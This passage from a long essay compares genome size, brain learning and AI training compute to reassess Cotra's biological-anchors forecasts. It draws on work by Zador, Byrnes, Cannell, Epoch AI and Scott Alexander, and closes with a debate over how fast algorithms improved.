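This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to hold a complete table of the possible connections between its neurons. It has 302 neurons, so the table would have 302 × 302 ≈ 90,000 entries, and its genome can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits.

A human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) also points out that development has to follow general rules instead of a "look-up table".

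An estimate of how much of an adult brain comes from learning should compare the genome with the information the brain stores, not with its number of synapses. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes originally compared a genome of under a gigabyte with more than 100 trillion synapses and concluded that nearly everything in an adult brain must be learned. He added a correction after a reader objected. If 100 trillion synapses were arranged in a perfectly regular grid, they would store no information, because a single sentence could describe them. Byrnes has put the information stored in an adult brain at about 10 gigabytes and later at no more than about 100, so the whole genome would come to between 1% and 8% of it. Only part of the genome has anything to do with the brain, and he still thinks people learn almost all of what they know.

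But a small genome could contain the results of a lot of training. The chess programs that Byrnes cites have under 50 million parameters and play better than any person. At one byte per parameter, a trained program would take up under 50 megabytes, so 15 of them would fit in a human genome. Zador describes a very capable network in just one line, as the network that plays Go as well as possible given the rules, but finding that network still requires a search.

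### Burrows and maps

Some animals can do a lot with very little experience. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. It is harder to show that a complicated behaviour is unlearned, and one of Zador's best examples is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When biologists gave pups of one species to foster mothers of another, the pups still built burrows like those of their biological parents.

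This experiment rules out teaching by the parents, but not practice. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It could practise until its song sounded right, and every bird of its species would end up with a similar song without a teacher. Deer mice might learn to dig their own species' burrows in the same way if they inherited a preference for a certain kind of burrow.

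Zador's other good example is the rat's sense of place. Rats have neurons called place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Each cell becomes active when the rat is in a particular spot, and together the cells form a map. Researchers found that such a map appears the first time rat pups explore an open space outside the nest. Place cells form a new map in each new environment, so the pups must learn the details, but they seem to inherit the ability to make maps. Zador describes this ability as scaffolding that lets animals learn quickly.

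He also argues more generally that natural selection favours ability at birth. Suppose that newborns of one species have 98% of their adult ability, while newborns of another have 50% and need a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species should outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month. Learning is useful when conditions change too quickly for inherited behaviour to adapt. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, for example, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

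People depend on learning far more than mice do. Zador told his employer, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, that we spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals, though he thinks we are also born with circuits ready for language. Burrowing in mice is therefore only weak evidence about how much of a scientist's or programmer's ability is innate.

### Which parts of the brain work at birth?

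Byrnes accepts that animals inherit many behaviours, but objects that Zador treats the brain as a single system. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, do nothing useful until they have learned to. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to another brainstem circuit that makes the mice run away.

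Byrnes doesn't think the other 90% starts as a blank slate. It has innate learning rules, a large-scale layout, and settings such as how quickly each region learns. But engineers also choose all of these for an artificial network before training it.

Part of his evidence is that the cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, although different areas deal with vision, language and planning. This makes sense if every area uses much the same learning method on different inputs, but would be hard to explain if each area came with its own knowledge.

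He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, small neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Their local connections are probably random, since a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify them all. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a structure that seems to do a similar job. Cells that receive randomly mixed signals can't use them until they have learned which ones are informative.

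Experiments on babies could test his view more directly, but they are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, so any ability an experiment finds at that age may have been learned. Researchers must also work out which part of the brain produces the behaviour. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, head or limb movements at birth.

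Byrnes is quite confident in his view but unsure how many neuroscientists share it. He expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree, along with people who describe evolution as a kind of pretraining for the cortex.

Even if he is right, engineers may need more than a learning algorithm. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that, in Byrnes's theory, the brainstem and hypothalamus also supply the rewards that determine what the rest of the brain learns. Having offspring comes too late in life to teach a young animal anything, so animals also find play and exploration rewarding. The rewards differ between species, so young squirrels attend to acorns, and babies to faces and voices.

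There is some evidence that much of what we inherit is in these regions. A 2023 study of mice found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types. If Byrnes's theory is right, babies inherit something between a short program and a trained network. They know almost nothing about the world, but they have a detailed set of rewards that guides them towards what they need to learn. Byrnes expects engineers to write their own rewards, starting with the easy and obvious ones and improving them by trial and error. Each full-length attempt would add to the cost of training.

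### Networks that work before they learn

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues later tested how much ability can fit into a small artificial genome. A large network did a task, and a much smaller one served as the genome. As in HyperNEAT, the small network generates the large one by setting the strength of each connection, here from binary labels for the two neurons it joins.

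To find a good genome, the researchers trained the large network for a while and then adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections as closely as it could. They used the small network to generate a new large one, trained that, and repeated the process hundreds of times. Finally, they tested a newly generated large network before it had done any learning of its own. These are the results for recognising images, where guessing would score 10%:

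| Task | Compression | Score before learning | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The large network for digits has 636,010 parameters, and the genome that produced the 94% score has only 1,973. In the video game BeamRider, the generated networks played almost as well as fully trained ones at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, the researchers highlight a compression of only 4.9-fold, but that network had just 6,092 parameters before compression.

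None of these ratios is close to the 600,000 that the human brain would need. The method might compress larger networks further, because the labels grow slowly with the number of neurons. Ten binary digits can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and 37 can distinguish 10^11. But the genome also has to encode any knowledge the network has at birth, and these experiments can't show how little information that could take for a brain.

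They also give mixed evidence on whether inherited ability makes later learning faster. With the photographs, the generated networks had a head start but then improved no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same score. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. But in the cheetah task, the generated networks adapted to 50% stronger gravity much faster than copies of a fully trained network, which had learned odd tricks such as making the cheetah slide along on its back.

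The small genomes took a lot of computation to find. Ordinary training on the digits took about 20 passes through the training images. The search for a genome took 500 rounds of a sixth of a pass each, or about 83 passes, plus the work of adjusting the small network. For the photographs, each of the 500 rounds took ten passes, or 5,000 in all. The resulting genome has only 14,958 parameters, and nobody could tell from its size how much computation finding it took.

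Finding a good genome is harder for evolution than it was for Shuvaev and colleagues, who used gradient descent and let each genome incorporate what the previous large network had learned. An animal's genes don't record what it learns during its life, so natural selection can only favour the animals that happen to inherit better genes.

### Lifetimes multiplied by trials

The size of a genome therefore doesn't settle the cost of training, because a short program can still be expensive to find. If developers have to train each candidate for a full lifetime before they can judge it, then

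training cost = cost of one lifetime × number of lifetimes tried.

At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime and the 2020 price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this gives:

| Lifetimes tried | Training cost | Price in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 × 1 = 10^24 FLOP | $10 million |
| 1,000 | 10^24 × 10^3 = 10^27 FLOP | $10 billion |
| 10^6 | 10^24 × 10^6 = 10^30 FLOP | $10 trillion |

The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP equals 10^17 human lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP each. That is more human brains than have ever existed, because nearly all of Cotra's total comes from tiny worms. A generous estimate for our ancestors since they split from those of chimpanzees is 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or 2 × 10^12 lifetimes.

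The total for 1,000 lifetimes, 10^27 FLOP, is also Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor, but her factor of 1,000 mainly allows for a machine that learns less efficiently than a child. If a machine needed 1,000 times as much computation as a child to learn, and developers also needed 1,000 trials to find a good design, they would use 10^24 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^30 FLOP.

Developers only have to search for a working design once. After that, training another system from scratch takes one lifetime of computation, and copying the trained system takes almost none.

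### How engineers can avoid full trials

Engineers usually test new designs on small models. Suppose they try 1,000 designs, each with a thousandth of the computation in a lifetime, and then train the best one in full. The total is

1,000 × 10^21 + 10^24 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

compared with 10^27 for 1,000 full lifetimes. But this only works if the designs that do well in small tests also do well at full scale. A method that is good at learning over many years might show no advantage in a test equivalent to 12 days.

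Engineers can also reuse what an existing model has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers in about 20 passes through the images, but needed only one pass when they started with a network that had already learned to recognise photographs. Byrnes thinks developers of a brain-like system might similarly keep its knowledge while they change the way it learns, and only occasionally start again from nothing. They would have to design the system so that they could move its knowledge from one version to the next.

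Zador points out that engineers who reuse a network usually copy all or much of it, while animals can pass on far less because whatever an animal inherits has to fit into its genome. He thinks this limit may help by favouring general rules that also work in new situations.

Human text is probably the most useful thing engineers can borrow. It records what people have learned over thousands of years, often after many failures, so a model that learns from a chemistry textbook doesn't have to repeat the experiments. A commenter on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* compares this to watching other people run through a maze full of deadly traps before trying it yourself. Early humans had no such record. Byrnes adds that they had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, or to listen when nobody was sharing.

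Text doesn't lower the lifetime estimate, because the 32 years of learning already include school and books, but it could do much more to replace what evolution did. People's writing reflects how they think, which depends partly on what they inherited, so a model that learns to predict their writing may pick up some of the results of evolution without repeating evolution's search. In 2019, Zador wrote that artificial networks couldn't approach the language, reasoning or common sense of a four-year-old. Language models trained largely on text have since gone far beyond a four-year-old in language and reasoning, which is strong evidence that developers can get at least these abilities without rerunning evolution.

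The models still need much more experience than children do, about 100 lifetimes of reading in GPT-3's case. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LLM catapult*, lists this need among the puzzles about neural networks that have no good answer. Zador's work suggests that children need less because they inherit so much. If so, developers might make up the difference with more text. Byrnes thinks the brain has a better learning algorithm. If he is right, more text won't make models learn as efficiently as children, and the cost of matching them depends on how many trials developers need to find that algorithm.

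## What trained models show about the ratio of training cost to running cost

For a language model of known size, we can work out both what it cost to train and what it costs to run. Dividing training compute by the compute the model uses per subjective second gives a length of time, which is how long the model could run at human speed on the compute that trained it. We can do the same division for a person. On the lifetime view, a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and takes 10^24 FLOP to train, so its ratio is

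10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 seconds,

which is simply the 32 years that Cotra assumed. The brain figure cancels out. Someone who prefers 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s gets the same ratio, so comparing ratios avoids the uncertainty about synapses and spikes.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at 2 FLOP for each it uses 2 × 1.75 × 10^11 = 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At a reading speed of three tokens per subjective second, it runs at

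3.5 × 10^11 × 3 ≈ 10^12 FLOP/s,

about a thousandth of the brain figure. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, and the backward pass triples the cost of each one:

3.5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 × 3 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

GPT-3's ratio of training compute to running compute is 3 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per second = 3 × 10^11 seconds, or 300 times the ratio for a brain. Reading the training text at three tokens per second would take 10^11 seconds, or 100 lifetimes, and the backward pass accounts for the remaining factor of three. That factor slightly overstates the gap, because the brain figure already includes learning and GPT-3's running compute doesn't. Counting learning in both would reduce the gap to a factor of 100.

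GPT-3's training compute was therefore about a third of the raw lifetime anchor. GPT-3 took a thousandth as much compute to run as a brain, but it was trained on a hundred times as much experience.

### Why larger models have larger ratios

The FLOP per token appear in both costs, so they cancel. The factor of three for training also cancels the reading speed of three tokens per second. At this speed, the ratio in seconds equals the number of training tokens, and it grows with model size only because developers train larger models on more data. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the parameters doubles the ratio.

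| System | Running FLOP/s | Training FLOP | Ratio in seconds | Ratio compared with a brain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, lifetime view | 10^15 | 10^24 | 10^9 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^11 | 300 |
| Chinchilla | 4 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 16,000 |
| Brain-sized model, Chinchilla rule | 10^15 | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 million |

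Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That implies about 40 training tokens per parameter, twice the number in the Chinchilla rule. Developers often exceed the rule because a smaller model trained on more data takes less compute to run, and this further raises the ratio of training compute to running compute.

Nobody has trained the model in the last row. If it used its parameters as GPT-3 does, it would have 10^15 ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 of them and need 20 times as many training tokens, or 3.3 × 10^15. Training would take 10^15 × 3.3 × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^30 FLOP. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay about what developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, cites a similar estimate by Gwern, who thought a brain-sized transformer would need 10^30 FLOP of training to predict the next word as well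 as a person.

Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with electricity the most likely limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train

√(2 × 10^29 ÷ 120) ≈ 4 × 10^13 parameters,

where 120 is 2 FLOP × 3 for training × 20 tokens. This model would run at about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a quarter of the brain figure.

### Where the seven orders of magnitude come from

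Byrnes's gap of about seven orders of magnitude compares training with a year of work instead of a second. In seconds, his 20 years of raising an engineer are 6.3 × 10^8. Karnofsky's "several hundred million" years, taken as 3 × 10^8, are

3 × 10^8 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^16 seconds.

That is about three times the ratio of the brain-sized model in the table, so extending the Chinchilla rule to a model as large as a brain reproduces nearly all of the gap. The gap is smaller for models that developers have trained, and the rest of it is extrapolation. GPT-3's ratio was about 500 times that of Byrnes's engineer, or less than three orders of magnitude, and Llama's is about 25,000 times, or a little over four.

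Shulman's suggestion that a brain would ideally learn for millions of years comes from the same kind of extrapolation. At three tokens per second, 3.3 × 10^15 tokens would take about 35 million years to read. Byrnes objects, in a note he added to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* in June 2023, that the brain's memory is far too small for this. He also doubts that the Chinchilla rule applies even approximately to the cortex, because he thinks the cortex learns so differently from a transformer.

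The objection about memory greatly shortens the estimated reading time. At one byte per parameter, Byrnes's estimates of 10 to 100 gigabytes allow 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. Reading 20 tokens for each parameter would take 2,000 to 20,000 years, which is still much longer than a lifetime but less than a thousandth of 35 million years.

Byrnes also points out that a human-like ratio would make training hard to regulate. If a gaming PC can run a human-level system and the ratio is 20, people could train one from scratch on hardware that no government can trace. A single card working at human speed would take 20 years, and a thousand cards would take about a week if they could divide the work perfectly. With a ratio of 3 × 10^8, the same thousand cards would need 300,000 years.

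### How much experience is in a second?

All of these ratios count a second of a person's life as three tokens, though people also see, hear and touch things. In a 2022 comparison of brains and artificial networks, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell measured experience in bits. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about 10^7 bits per second, after the retina has compressed the image, and that a token holds about 10 bits. A second of vision therefore carries about 300,000 times as many bits as three tokens.

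Measured this way, GPT-3 was trained on much less data than a person takes in. Its 300 billion training tokens hold 3 × 10^12 bits, which human eyes would deliver in 3 × 10^5 seconds, or about three and a half days. By Cannell's count, a person takes in about 10^16 bits by the age of 30.

Neither measure is clearly right. Most visual input nearly repeats what came a moment earlier, and people blind from birth learn to talk and reason well without any. But children also learn a great deal about the world that isn't in words. Changing the measure changes the ratio by more than five orders of magnitude, almost as much as the gap Byrnes was trying to explain, so some of that gap may come from counting experience in words.

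### Cannell's ranking of brains and networks

Cannell's main comparison doesn't need a ratio. He multiplies the operations a brain performs each second by the time the animal takes to mature, and compares the total with a network's training compute. He calls this total cumulative optimization power, and argues that it predicts ability well for any brain or network with a reasonably efficient design. He allows 100 operations per second for each synapse. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its total is

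10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^17 operations.

His table includes these entries:

| Brain or network | Total operations |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | 10^11 |
| Network that reads handwritten digits | 10^14 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, which classifies images | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
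| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell concludes that the human brain is exceptional mainly in how much training it gets. He predicted from the growth of training runs that AI would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of this happening by 2032. He thought this might take new algorithms, but expected researchers to find them once they could afford to test enough ideas at this scale.

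The order of the table is plausible but hard to check, because no test can be given to both a bee and AlexNet. Cannell had to use his own judgment to decide whether VPT belongs near a cat or a raven, and VPT learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, while cats get no comparable help. His total for the human brain is ten times the raw lifetime anchor because he allows ten times as many operations per synapse as a brain figure of 10^15 FLOP per second implies. With the lower allowance, the total for every animal would fall by a factor of ten, and the totals for the networks would stay the same.

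A large number of operations doesn't produce learning by itself. Cannell includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which did the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 operations without learning anything.

His approach also treats a large system that learns briefly as equal to a small one that learns for a long time. Chinchilla and the brain's language areas have similar total compute, but he estimates that a person takes in about 3 × 10^9 words by age 30, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 × 10^12 tokens. If total compute is what matters, the difference in ratios between brains and models is less important than it looks, because developers can make up for a smaller model with more data.

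### Training runs since GPT-3

GPT-4 passed the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of about 20 in 2023, and later models have gone much further:

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Childhoods at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | Nearly 1,000 |

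The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which listed it as the largest known training run. The higher figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which cites the *New York Times*. The newspaper put OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, at 1.8 × 10^19 calculations. GPT-6 Astra, eight years later, took about 50 million times as many.

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Growth hasn't been steady for every company. Each GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than the 10^27 FLOP it would have needed in 2025 to continue that pattern.

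A developer doesn't need the largest run to build a leading model, either. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the models it released in 2026 used at most 10^26 FLOP, or 100 childhoods, including the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. A commenter noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

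Many of the published training compute totals are estimates by outsiders. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its test scores. Such an estimate can't be used as evidence of how much compute those scores require.

### What passing 10^24 FLOP shows

With the methods of 2023, 20 childhoods of compute were not enough to train GPT-4 to do everything an educated adult can do. This is stronger evidence against the lifetime figure as a forecast for ordinary language models than PaLM gave a year earlier, with 2.5 childhoods of compute.

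This is much weaker evidence about Byrnes's version of the lifetime view, because nobody has used the compute the way a brain does. Meta trained Llama with 40 childhoods' worth of compute, but the model runs at about 1/400 of the brain figure and was trained on 5,500 lifetimes' worth of reading. A transformer that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s and trained on one lifetime of reading would see 3 × 10^9 tokens, or one for every 55,000 parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, it should have over a million times as many tokens. It would almost certainly learn badly, and Byrnes would agree, since he expects the brain's abilities to need a different algorithm. Larger training runs of the usual kind can't show whether such an algorithm exists.

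The models have also learned things that no person learns in one lifetime. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. Very few mathematicians could do the same, and the model can also write software and answer questions about law or medicine. Yet when Epoch tried current models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Training with a thousand childhoods' worth of compute has produced models that are well above human level in some respects and below it in others, so there may be no single amount of training compute at which models match people.

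GPT-6 Astra's training compute was about 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of Cotra's final median for the lifetime anchor. But her estimate assumed the algorithms of 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with six more years of improvements. Training an equally capable model with 2020 algorithms would have taken more compute, so depending on how quickly algorithms improved, GPT-6 Astra may already have passed the anchor.

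### A requirement that falls every year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Forecasters therefore multiply the FLOP in a training run by the improvement in algorithms since some starting year, and call the result effective compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^27. We can also say that the FLOP required for a given ability has halved. An estimate like 3 × 10^34 FLOP is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which year's algorithms it assumes.

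Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander blames the late dates in Cotra's report mostly on this part of the calculation. He uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. Computation alone grew 3.6 times a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, which implies that they expected computation to grow by 3.6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.8 times. Their forecasts were therefore too low by a factor of 1.3 for computation and 2.3 for algorithms, which together account for the whole error (1.3 × 2.3 ≈ 3).

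Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't work directly on a task that no system can do yet, and because they might have to improve vision, language and movement separately. Contrary to Cotra's assumption, Alexander says, later research found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made most of the possible improvements.

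### Did the choice of anchor matter?

Alexander also argues that the disputes over anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and the differences between horizons are small compared with the 12 orders of magnitude that AI had to cross.

A simple calculation can test this. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, the time until developers reach a given requirement is

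years = log10(requirement ÷ (3 × 10^23)) ÷ log10(yearly growth).

For Cotra's medians, this gives:

| Anchor | Requirement (2020 algorithms) | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 19.8 | 10.7 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
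| Evolution | 10^41 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

(Cotra expected growth to slow down in later decades, which is why her own median was around 2050 and not 2040.)

Correcting the growth rate brings the date for the medium anchor forward by about nine years. Moving from the long anchor to the short one brings the date forward by almost 13 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, but by only seven at the observed rate. Those two anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is more than half of the 12 that Alexander mentions. He is right that dropping the outer anchors would hardly have changed Cotra's median, because she had spread her weights on both sides of the middle. But someone who believed in only one of the outer anchors would have got a very different date.

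Crox's results also show that the training requirement mattered. His starting version of Davidson's model predicted full automation of the economy in 2040. Using Epoch's growth rates alone moved this to late 2034, and lowering the training requirement alone, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, moved it to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and his average across faster and slower scenarios was 2030. Alexander cites the 2030 date as the result of putting Epoch's numbers into the model, but that date also depends on the lower training requirement.

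He estimated that requirement from what AI systems could already do, not from biology. He guessed that the systems of 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP.

### How much did algorithms improve?

Alexander's explanation depends on algorithms having become three times as efficient each year. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) disputes figures like that. Byrnes thinks the switch to transformers around 2018 was very important, but that later changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30% a year. Cotra assumed the same rate.

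He argues that Epoch's higher estimate results largely from how it was calculated. Transformers' advantage over older networks grows with model size. Suppose they were N times as efficient at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers had changed only the size of their models after 2018, Epoch's method would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The Chinchilla correction has the same effect, since it also matters more in larger training runs.

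Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, checks his view against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

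Byrnes's breakdown is a guess, chosen to show that his view can fit the total. Excluding hardware, it leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. Most of that comes from data and engineering. Byrnes expects the engineering gains to run out, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip. Better data may lower the training requirements for some abilities much more than for others.

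The answer affects how we should judge Cotra's anchors. GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP is worth more in 2020 terms if algorithms improved quickly:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Over six years | GPT-6 Astra in 2020 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 1.9 times | 47 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 3 times | 730 | 7 × 10^29 |

If progress was as slow as Byrnes thinks, developers have reached 2026's AI abilities with less effective compute than even the adjusted lifetime anchor predicted. AI would then have arrived ahead of Cotra's forecast mainly because these abilities needed less compute than her larger anchors suggested, and Alexander would be wrong to attribute the forecast's error mostly to the growth rate.

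If algorithms did improve threefold each year, his explanation still works, provided transformative AI is a few years away. Growth of 10.7 times a year would multiply 7 × 10^29 by about 13,000 over four more years, to roughly 10^34 FLOP, close to the medium anchor. But if models like those of 2026 are enough to transform the economy, that anchor was at least 40,000 times too high, however fast algorithms improved.
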